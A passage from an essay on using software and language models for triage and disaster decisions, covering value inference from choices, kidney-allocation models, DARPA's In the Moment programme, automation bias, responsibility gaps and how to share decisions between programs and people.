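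Moving the cows came first in 77 per cent of the simulated cases. This figure depends on how widely the analysts varied the data and the weights, so it isn't the probability that moving the cows was the right decision. It also mixes doubts about facts with disagreements about values. A program should report the two separately, because a new measurement can resolve only the doubts about facts.

Triage software that reported its uncertainty accurately would often show a tie. SOFA scores can change within hours, and two patients with 5 and 6 points may fall into different tiers although the scores barely help predict which of them is more likely to live. The program should show them as equal unless the difference is larger than the known error for patients like them. With a score as weak as the one Hermsen and colleagues tested, most patients would then be tied, and tie-breaking rules, such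 as a lottery or priority for health workers, would decide between them.

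## Taking the values from people's choices or from language models

Every method so far has required somebody to write down the values as weights, constraints or rules for breaking ties. Some designers instead have a program infer the values from people's decisions. Others give the dilemma to a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it and will answer moral questions.

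Nobody then has to choose a moral theory or state a weight. This is attractive because people seem to be better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should count, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) observe in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. The participants who weighed criteria for nuclear accidents had similar trouble.

The main assumption is that the choices are worth copying. If a medic favours friends, a program that imitates the medic perfectly will favour them too.

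### How a program infers weights

In a common method, people choose between pairs of options and a program looks for the weights that best predict their choices:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ_F β_F × (A_F − B_F)

P(A) is the probability that the person picks A over B, A_F is the amount of feature F in option A, and β_F is the weight of that feature.

Suppose the mayor works through a few hundred imaginary floods, and the best-fitting weights are 0.1 for each expected life saved and 0.002 for each life-year. One life then counts as much as 50 life-years. In the flood case, L saves 14 more lives than S but 650 fewer life-years. The right-hand side is 1.4 − 1.3, or 0.1, so the program predicts that she would pick L about 52 per cent of the time. If she made the same trade-offs more consistently, both weights might be ten times as large, and the prediction would be 73 per cent. The percentage therefore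 shows how reliably she would choose L, not how much better L is.

A person's choices reflect both her forecasts and her values, which an objective function keeps separate. Weights inferred from her choices will therefore mislead if she used information that the program didn't have. For example, she may have passed over a care home in several exercises because she expected the road to it to flood. A program that records only lives and life-years will infer that she cares more about younger people.

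### Learning who should get a kidney

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a donor had died and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive the kidney. The surgeon was half asleep, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. They propose a program that would predict what the surgeon would choose in better conditions:

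1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Clarify the answers, add features that moral theories consider relevant, and check the list with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients whose features conflict and ask who should get the kidney. Participants can also flip a coin, which reveals the differences they consider too small to matter.
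4. Use machine learning to find which features, in which combinations, predict each person's choices.
5. Correct for ignorance, confusion and bias. Researchers could, for example, give some participants more information and measure how far their answers move.

In early surveys, almost all respondents agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion and wealth. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependents.

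The method doesn't assume that only consequences matter, or that they matter at all. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg see this as an advantage because philosophers disagree about which principles to program. They also doubt that a computer could obtain the information required to apply a consequentialist principle, and warn that a program designed to minimise suffering and death might kill everyone. That danger is remote for a program that can only rank patients on a list.

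A consequentialist would instead object that the program will penalise a patient for past drinking if most participants would, even where the transplant would do that patient just as much good. The final step removes only attitudes that people would give up if they were better informed and less confused, so a considered wish to punish might survive. A majority also cannot reliably identify its own biases. In the surveys that Savulescu used for his ventilator algorithm, respondents favoured non-disabled patients.

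Giving each feature a fixed weight may also misrepresent these judgements. Many people see having five children as a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if that parent has been convicted of child abuse. A program can learn such interactions, but the number of comparisons it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the doctor to make the final decision. If the program disagreed with a surgeon, the surgeon would have a reason to stop and think, or to consult an ethics committee if there was time.

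### People who change their answers

The method works only if people's preferences last long enough to measure. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this with 404 participants who each completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants chose one patient from each of 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients. Six pairs appeared twice per session, with the features in a different order each time so that participants wouldn't remember the pairs.

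On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair of patients about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

Some of this inconsistency is harmless, because people wavered most over patients whom their other choices suggested they valued almost equally. By their own standards, it matters little which answer a program copies. The changes in how some participants weighted features between sessions matter more. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a program should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of them. We can't decide this from choices alone, because a person may start ignoring a feature either after thinking harder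 or after growing tired.

Asking people for their reasons can also change their answers. Some participants interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether dependents should count while explaining their view. A quick survey would have recorded an opinion they gave up within minutes.

### A model trained on ethics cases

The records of hospital ethics committees, which advise on difficult cases, are another source of choices. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built a program that advises whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. It is based on three principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy.

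The program is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a fact or a moral concept and each link has a weight. The node for autonomy, for example, receives input from the patient's age, capacity to decide and written wishes. Hildt (2025) explains in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the map has 21 nodes and 54 links, and that the researchers trained it on 69 published cases that had come before ethics committees. Its output runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as approval.

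The program agreed with the ethics experts in 92 per cent of training cases and 75 per cent of test cases. The drop suggests that it had partly fitted the peculiarities of its training cases, a common problem with so few examples. Hildt finds the 0.5 cut-off arbitrary and adds that people from different backgrounds may understand "autonomy" differently. Users can still see which concepts led to a recommendation.

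Meier and colleagues left out justice, the fourth principle in the theory they used, to avoid building in political and economic assumptions. The program therefore considers one patient at a time and can't decide between two patients who need the last ventilator. Including justice would require choosing a rule for adding up welfare, which the method was supposed to avoid. Meier and colleagues present the program as a proof of concept. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares it with ChatGPT and finds that the two make different kinds of mistakes, so an ideal adviser would combine features of both.

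### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The US defence research agency DARPA has tried to copy the priorities of individual medics. Its In the Moment (ITM) programme aims to develop algorithms that people will trust to make battlefield triage decisions independently, according to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024). The programme focuses on cases where trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines "trust" as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

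*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of this approach. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the answers as high or low on one of six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing with current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. Utilitarianism meant trying to save the most people, and the user could turn it up or down.

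To steer a model, the researchers described the desired attribute in its instructions. They sampled five answers under those instructions and five under the opposite instructions, counted the second five as votes against, and chose the answer with the most net votes. Meta's Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, matched the target answer about 50 per cent of the time without steering. With steering, it did so 83 per cent of the time for high settings of an attribute and 86 per cent for low ones. Utilitarianism and risk aversion were among the harder attributes to steer towards.

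The labels are less clear than these percentages make them seem. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant has six casualties. The medic can treat three of them well and leave three to the assistant, or share the work so that all six have a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first plan risk-averse. If the chances of survival are 90 per cent for the medic's patients and 10 per cent for the assistant's under the first plan, and 50 per cent for everyone under the second, both plans save three people on average, and the first does make the total more predictable. But a medic who chooses the second plan may want every patient to have a fair chance, and the program would record that choice as a taste for risk.

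In later work, *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the language model score the options instead of choosing one. The model scored every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, with five similar examples as a guide, and a separate formula selected the option whose scores were closest to the target profile. They tested this on questions from an online forum and on ratings of chatbot answers. Kitware, which built the system, describes its use in triage in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

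The table gives an invented example, in which a vehicle has crashed and the medic can treat only one casualty.

| | Favours the blameless | Favours own unit | Distance from medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medic's profile | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Treat a civilian who was hit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Treat the driver, from the medic's unit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The program treats the civilian. Anyone can inspect the scores, which is an advantage over asking a model for a verdict. But the formula contains no term for survival unless the designer adds one. If the driver were bleeding to death and the civilian had a broken wrist, the distances would be the same.

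### The evaluation with military medics

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, evaluated the approach with 64 military medical staff, using four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients by their connection to the medic's own military unit.
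- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger during triage.
- Search or stay is how far someone would look for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

Participants first made decisions in an assessment that measured these attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions by an AI system steered to a profile similar to their own, by one steered to a very different profile, and by an unsteered baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

 

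Trust rose weakly with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Both options were programs, so this result doesn't show how often medics would hand decisions over to software. The assessment also predicted some behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties.

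### Whether a medic's priorities are fit to copy

These results measure how willing people are to delegate, not whether the decisions were right. A medic who strongly favours his own unit may well trust a system that does the same, and the alignment score will be high whether or not more patients survive.

An impartial consequentialist would reject both merit focus and affiliation focus, because a life saved counts the same whoever caused the crash and whichever side the casualty belongs to. In *ALIGN* (2025), an unsteered model treated a thief first because the thief had the worse injuries. After researchers steered it towards moral desert, it first treated the person who had tried to stop the thief. Affiliation focus also conflicts with the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

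A consequentialist could defend some loyalty by its effects, perhaps because soldiers take necessary risks more readily if they trust their own medics. That claim would need evidence, and a medic's preference doesn't provide it. The other two attributes mix values with forecasts. A medic's decision to search for more casualties depends partly on how many the medic expects to find, so a program that copies such decisions may also copy a bad estimate.

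DARPA's best defence is that where experts disagree, there is no agreed standard to use instead. But experts can disagree even when one answer would save more people. Kitware already uses a physiology simulator to generate patients with realistic injuries, so it seems feasible to compare the systems by simulated survivors as well as by trust.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that whether to delegate to a system depends on how accurate its beliefs are and how much it can do, as well as on whether it shares the user's values. A medic, for example, might reasonably prefer a program that can recognise internal bleeding even if it shares none of her loyalties.

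### The British trials and the second phase

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with ITM's methods in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the trials covered merit and affiliation focus, and the quality and length of life a patient could expect. Medics answered dilemmas at a desk, then worked through mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. They reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities did or didn't match theirs and said whether they would delegate to it. Dstl told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI, so their answers reflect its decisions rather than their attitudes to machines. The announcement gave no results.

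ITM's second phase began in April 2025 and moved to cybersecurity, where a system has to weigh keeping data secret against keeping services running. Kitware describes its aim as "human-off-the-loop" delegation. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) sets a target of raising delegation from 60 to 85 per cent but reports no results for cybersecurity. The underlying psychology is also unsettled, since in August 2025 DARPA's *SBIR*, a call for research proposals, still listed the claim that such attributes can be identified and measured as a hypothesis to validate.

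### How utilitarian language models are

A designer could ask a language model what to do instead of asking the medics. The Greatest Good Benchmark, which Giovanni Marraffini and colleagues published in 2024, tested 15 models on two parts of utilitarianism: accepting harm to some people to help more, and caring equally about everyone. Most models gave answers against the first and strongly in favor of the second. A model that answers this way would probably reject flooding the farm but count people in the care home and the district equally.

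Models' choices can reveal less impartial values. In February 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a scale of value to the answers, much as a program might for the mayor. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody had programmed that rate, and using it in a dispatch system would be indefensible.

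The figure probably doesn't describe a stable value, though. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed later in 2025 that models' apparent preferences shift with small changes in how a question is presented, including whether a neutral answer is available. A model forced to choose between two nationalities will produce a preference even if it would otherwise call the lives equal. This makes the exchange rate less alarming as evidence of what the model values, but it remains a problem for anyone who plans to use the answers, because a real dispatch program also has to choose.

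### Language models and kidney patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people's choices with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models chose as most people did in easy cases, but often differed when some features favoured one patient and some favoured another. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, which a consequentialist might welcome, and less to time on the waiting list. But they also often did not trade off a patient's criminal record, which has little to do with outcomes, against other features.

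Several models based every choice on one feature. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally favoured younger patients too, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness.

The models' answers also rarely varied. Across 14 pairs of patients, people went against the majority 17 per cent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. The models seldom chose to flip a coin when given the option. Dickerson and colleagues worry that this hides reasonable disagreement. But consistency is usually a virtue in an allocation rule, and a program that gave the minority's answer at random wouldn't help a hospital, which would do better to tell the doctor how people split.

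Training Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B on 3,960 choices made by 132 people raised its accuracy in predicting their later choices from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 per cent on the same data. For a short list of features, a hospital that uses the language model instead of the tree therefore gains no accuracy and loses a rule that people can read. The trained models also started to flip coins, but mostly in cases where the people had not.

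### Triage answers that depend on the question

Triage tests have found another kind of instability. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a Qwen model ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in a list of ten items. When choosing between only those two, it picked the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs. One possible explanation is that, with fewer items to compare, the model gives more consideration to what ringing in the ears might indicate, such as a neurological problem.

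Whatever the cause, the relative priority of two patients depended on whether eight others were on the list. Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed this, since the model gave almost the same answer every time. A developer would have to present the same patients in pairs, in full lists and in different words, and have a person decide every case in which the order changed.

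## Dividing the decision between software and people

Giving the unstable cases to a person helps only if that person will decide them better than the program, or if there is another reason for a person to decide. During a flood, exhausted officials with ten minutes to choose may well do worse.

### An adviser that applies its user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed software that would advise people on what their own principles require. Users supply the values, perhaps by answering questions about example cases. The program gathers the facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those values. A strict utilitarian's adviser would use only expected utility, while a Catholic's would apply Catholic doctrine. They based the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer",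 an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no personal stake or distorting emotions.

The proposal depends on the claim that people often fall short of their own standards, especially in emergencies. For example, fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is, and racial bias distorts the judgements of people who sincerely believe in equality. Giubilini and Savulescu also note that outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not.

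That example is weaker than it looks, because a quarantine would do little against malaria, which mosquitoes spread, or HIV, which doesn't spread through casual contact. Tuberculosis is a better comparison because it spreads through the air. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore have good reasons that the comparison leaves out, and a program would have the same flaw if its designer omitted how a disease spreads.

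The adviser also needs values that are settled before the emergency, but some of the people who compared kidney patients changed their priorities within two weeks. Giubilini and Savulescu see an advantage in values that can change, since surprising advice could prompt users to revise either their principles or their judgement of the case. That could work for a council reviewing its flood plan in spring, but a mayor has no time to rethink her principles at night while the river is rising.

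To stop people from using the adviser for bad ends, a panel of experts would install moral filters, such as a rule against recommending killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the adviser would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified, but they expect it to help with everyday choices. However, many of those rare cases arise in disasters. The adviser could not help the mayor decide whether D is one of them, even though people were supposed to need its help most in emergencies. The case for the adviser is strongest for tasks that require a lot of information and little moral judgement, such as tracking which roads are open and how many people are in each building.

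### Relief from tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) defends delegation on different grounds, arguing that it can spare people from having to choose. He calls a choice tragic if two obligations conflict and fulfilling one doesn't cancel the other. Following Bernard Williams, he likens such conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. Someone who learns that their wedding was on a Saturday stops believing it was on a Friday, but someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still regret missing New York. Similarly, a mayor who sends the crews to the levee may feel that she has failed the care-home residents, whom she could have saved for certain.

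People can deny that anything was lost, pass the choice to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person often just moves the distress, as with Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatising material so that users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it could remove the burden altogether. Danaher adds that this works only if people accept a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for some harm caused through a machine. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and wants people to keep making enough decisions themselves to stay in practice.

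Many consequentialists would deny that the mayor has any obligation left over once she has chosen the best option. Danaher replies that it's enough if people feel the conflict or are unsure how to resolve it, which is surely true of most mayors. A consequentialist should also count an official's distress as a harm. But that harm is small compared with a death, so it rarely justifies a system that saves fewer people.

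A simpler way to avoid choosing is to draw lots. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, a lottery spares them from judging whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries suit evenly balanced cases, and notes that computers can run large ones. He argues that many other choices, such as how to divide money between hospitals, are not evenly balanced. For these, people want a system that weighs the considerations, and machine learning can take in more data than a person can.

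This answers the objection but creates another problem, because a program needs weights to compare the options. If the council sets them, it has made the tragic choice in advance and is responsible for it. If the program learns them from data and nobody knows what they are, nobody can check that it is reliable, which Danaher himself requires. He suggests that designers might sometimes prefer an opaque system because it hides the trade-offs. That seems a bad choice for a public authority, because if a data error removed the care home from the calculation, the mayor would see the same output as if the program had weighed the residents' lives and ranked another option higher.

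The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. A hospital's managers can't escape blame for how its budget is divided just because a machine divided it. Danaher compares delegation to two farmers asking an arbitrator to divide a field. They may be blameless for asking even if the arbitrator divides it badly. However, both farmers agreed to the arbitration, unlike the people in the flood's path, and an arbitrator can explain the result.

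Danaher is right that it would be unfair to blame a mayor for 90 deaths if she made a reasonable choice and the levee failed. But the law could protect her from blame even if she made the choice herself. He also suggests public insurance funds that would compensate victims even if no one was at fault, and those would work just as well when a person decides.

### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

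One argument against delegation is that machines lack something needed to make moral decisions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. She argues that they couldn't be moral agents, because a moral agent acts for moral reasons and can answer for what it does. She says that only someone who has felt pain, or something like it, can understand that pain is a reason to stop. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, since it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Software can only represent values as a list with a number for each one's importance, which is roughly what an objective function is.

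Véliz argues that instructions only approximate moral reasons, in reply to the possible objection that a machine is good enough if it always behaves like a moral agent. A program with a rule never to make people cry would not vaccinate children, and an exception for vaccines would not cover the cases nobody thought of. She also warns that treating algorithms as agents would let the people who build and use them escape responsibility.

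Her argument about approximations doesn't depend on her view of feelings. A program that minimises deaths might leave people on a roof for two days because they would survive, and nobody would notice the mistake if the program also dispatched the boats. If it only advised a mayor, the mayor could notice the mistake before acting. The argument therefore counts against automatic action in situations that designers haven't foreseen, but not against advice. A tool that only informs people, such as a river gauge, can be useful without feelings.

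Robert Sparrow's objection applies to advice. He holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it, a view Susienka quotes in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. A survivor of an earlier flood who tells the mayor that she must not abandon the low district speaks from experience that no program has. But an argument or a forecast can be sound whoever makes it. Sparrow's point is a reason for a program to present consequences and arguments, and for the mayor to give no extra weight to the words "you should" from the program.

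### What the person affected deserves

Susienka argues that even a correct decision can wrong someone if no person takes responsibility for it. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who have duties to particular people. In her view, a patient who can't have a life-saving treatment deserves a doctor who understands what this means for their life, endorses the decision and explains it. A doctor who merely reads out a program's result fails to treat the patient as an equal. She also objects that such results are about people who resemble the patient in a few respects, not about the patient.

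This second complaint is a reason for someone to check whether a survival score fits the patient, but it can't be an objection to survival scores in general, because doctors use statistics too. Susienka herself accepts that some people may prefer a machine, for instance if officials have a history of treating people like them unfairly.

She sets aside cases where time is very short, such as the flood. A mayor with ten minutes can't consider 90 lives individually, and the people in danger would hardly want her to try. But the mayor can meet the families afterwards and explain why the crews went elsewhere. In slower decisions, such as who gets a ventilator or when families can return to a damaged street, the argument applies fully. Under it, a doctor may consult a score before deciding but may not leave the decision to the score, even if the score is always right.

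Susienka also thinks that delegation harms the people who delegate. People who have to apply a rule to someone in front of them keep asking whether it is a good rule. A consequentialist can welcome this argument because it is about correcting mistakes. An official who sends the pumps past the same neighbourhood in every flood may start to doubt the weights, whereas a program will keep applying them.

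### Loss of skill

People who stop making difficult decisions may get worse at them. There is little direct evidence about moral judgement, but a 2025 study of a medical skill is worrying. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of those done before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4 per cent of those done after the doctors had got used to it. The study didn't assign examinations at random, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

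A mayor may face only one great flood, so she has little skill to lose by relying on software. Software could even help her gain some by letting her practise on simulated floods. Dispatchers and triage nurses have more to lose because they develop judgement through thousands of decisions. Their skills could fade even if the software only gives advice, because someone can approve recommendations for years without ever working out an answer alone. Regular shifts or exercises without the software would reduce this risk, though work would be somewhat slower during them.

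### Missing and misplaced responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns may do things its makers could neither predict nor control, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for them. According to Danaher, a European Commission report on self-driving cars divided this problem into several gaps. After an accident there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation. An insurance fund can pay families after a flood, but they would still need someone to explain why the crews went to the levee.

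Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone wrongly blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the mayor approves L, the levee fails, and an inquiry finds that the program used an outdated survey. She may be blamed because she signed the order, even though she had only four minutes and no access to the survey. This objection applies especially to advice and approval, since no one signs the order in a fully automatic system.

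The town can prevent much of this by assigning duties before the flood. The engineers could be responsible for the survey, the council for the weights, the supplier for testing the software, and the mayor for reporting any relevant facts missing from the program's data. Large organisations without software also lose track of who decided what, so responsibility gaps are a reason to assign duties clearly rather than to avoid software.

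### What people do with a machine's advice

Most of these arguments allow software to give advice as long as people can judge it for themselves, but experiments on automation bias suggest that people often can't.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Advice from a program improved the experts' performance overall, but they also abandoned correct estimates after wrong advice, at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them more serious because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice. The study was small and tested only one task, but it suggests that counting how often people follow bad advice may not fully measure the effect of haste.

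Non-experts did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. Participants saw images labelled as enemies or civilians in quick succession, then identified one of them from memory and decided whether to launch a simulated drone strike. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answer, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Asking people to choose before they see a machine's advice is a common safeguard, but it did not prevent these changes.

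Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with recommendations from a language model. Half received recommendations without errors and scored 84.9 per cent on average. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3 per cent.

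In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a trolley problem and an answer from ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgements shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers found that people followed advice no more readily when it came with reasons. They concluded that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. That fits Danaher's view that people want to hand over such choices, but it also suggests that they may do so without checking whether the adviser is any good.

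However, people say they distrust machine advisers. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants in total for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and were particularly averse to utilitarian advice from either. Even those who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

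These findings are compatible with the ones about influence, because Myers and Everett measured what people thought of an adviser, while Krügel and colleagues measured how people's judgements changed after they had read advice. A town's residents might therefore reject a program that ranks options by outcomes when the council presents it at a public meeting, and the mayor might still follow it without question on the night of a flood. The distrust is a good reason to publish the objective function before an emergency, when people can still change it, although it doesn't show that utilitarian advice is wrong.

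### Why approval may control nothing

Many organisations respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve every output. Suppose a program assigns crews to 100 emergency calls and gets five of them wrong. A dispatcher with a few seconds for each call might correct one of the five errors and mistakenly overrule two of the 95 correct assignments. Reviewing all 100 assignments and overruling three would look like careful supervision, but it would have raised the number of errors from five to six.

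To control the outcome, a person needs enough time, some information that doesn't come from the program, and a workable alternative. If the mayor's only evidence about the levee is the program's forecast, she can reject the recommendation but has no basis for doing so. And if the crews are already driving to the levee when the request for approval appears, refusing it may only leave them stranded between two sites.

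The mayor also has an incentive to follow the program. If people die after she follows it, she can say that she relied on the best available tool, but if she overruled it, everyone will ask why. Susienka cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who expects supervisors to be reluctant to intervene for similar reasons. An authority that wants a veto to work in practice has to protect people who use it in good faith, and require those who approve outputs to explain themselves as well.

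### Four ways to share the work

How much of the decision to leave to the software depends on how much time there is, whether people can undo the action, and how far they agree on values.

| Arrangement | What the person does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The software shows consequences without ranking | Compares the options and chooses | There are hours or days to decide, and people disagree about values |
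| The software ranks the options and gives reasons | Checks the ranking and chooses | There is time to question the forecast, and most people accept the weights |
| The software recommends one option, subject to a veto | Looks for mistakes | There are minutes to decide, and the person could recognise a mistake |
| The software acts within preset limits | Sets the limits in advance and can switch the system off | There are only seconds, a mistaken action does little harm, and people agree on the values |

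A display that leaves out the ranking can still bias its user through what it shows. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give the example of camera-linked software that quickly draws a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles. If it doesn't also highlight children, it may make the soldier less likely to notice them. A flood map that shows water depth but not where people live has the same fault.

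A system subject to a human veto may wait for approval or go ahead unless someone stops it, and the difference matters when the phone network fails. A warning siren should probably sound if nobody responds, because a needless warning does little harm. The diversion gate should stay shut in that case, because opening it could kill the people on the farm, which can't be undone.

Time spent on review has a cost that the town can estimate. Let *e* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects it, *h* the number of deaths that the correction would prevent, and *d* the number of additional deaths caused by the delay. If the reviewer never overrules a correct recommendation, a review saves lives on average only if

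*e* × *c* × *h* > *d*

Suppose a 20-minute review would lower the levee's chance of holding from 0.6 to 0.55, adding 4.5 expected deaths. Suppose also that the mayor would catch half of the program's mistakes and that each correction would prevent 30 deaths. The review would then save 1.5 lives on average if the program is wrong one time in ten, which is too few to justify the delay, but 6 if it is wrong four times in ten, which is enough. Shortening the review to five minutes might make it worthwhile in both cases.

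These figures don't settle who should decide when people disagree about values. The choice between saving more lives and saving more life-years may have to be made in minutes, but a program that recommends S applies somebody's contested answer to that question. The council should debate it before the flood and publish its decision. On the night of the flood, the mayor can then concentrate on whether the facts still match the plan.

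The town can use all four arrangements for the same flood. In spring, the council compares consequences without a ranking. A day before the peak, the software ranks possible shelter sites. As the water approaches, it recommends where to send the crews, and the siren sounds automatically at a preset river height. Stopping a lift when an earthquake warning arrives is also suited to automation, but opening the gate is not, however little time is left.

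### Two displays of the flood case

A display can weaken a person's control even if the law gives that person the final decision. The simplest version for the mayor would be one line:

> L: 36 deaths

This is quick to read but misleading, because 36 is an average and the real toll will be either 0 or 90. The line also hides the disagreement among the engineers and the decision to count lives. A fuller display could look like this:

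| | L: reinforce the levee | H: evacuate the care home | S: evacuate the low district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives and who dies | All 90 live, or all 90 die | 50 residents live, 40 people in the district die | 40 people in the district live, 50 residents die |
| Expected deaths | 18 to 54 | 40 | 50 |
| Expected life-years lost | 450 to 1,350 | 2,000 | 250 |

Below the table, the mayor would find four notes:

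- L has fewer expected deaths than H if the levee's chance of holding is above 56 per cent. The engineers' estimates run from 40 to 80 per cent.
- The council decided to count lives. Counting life-years would put S first across the whole range.
- A council rule removed option D, which would save all 90 people but kill 10 people on the farm.
- The crews can wait 15 minutes for an inspection of the levee.

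The mayor can now see that the best next step may be to send an inspector. Without the third note, she might assume that nobody had thought of diverting the water. The note also records whose rule protected the farm, which will matter to the families of anyone who dies in the town.

The fuller display takes perhaps two minutes to read, so it suits the mayor but not a dispatcher with ten seconds. Krügel and colleagues found that people don't always think about the reasons they are given. The town should therefore test both displays in exercises where the software sometimes uses a wrong head count or an old levee survey, and compare how many of these errors people catch with each.

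### Proposals from military medicine and command

Armed forces face the same problem with less time and more deception. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) proposes software that would support commanders without replacing them. It would combine consequentialist reasoning with fixed constraints and ideas from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Johnson calls for mandatory ways to override the software, training for specific situations, and "trust calibration", which aims to match people's trust in a system to its reliability.

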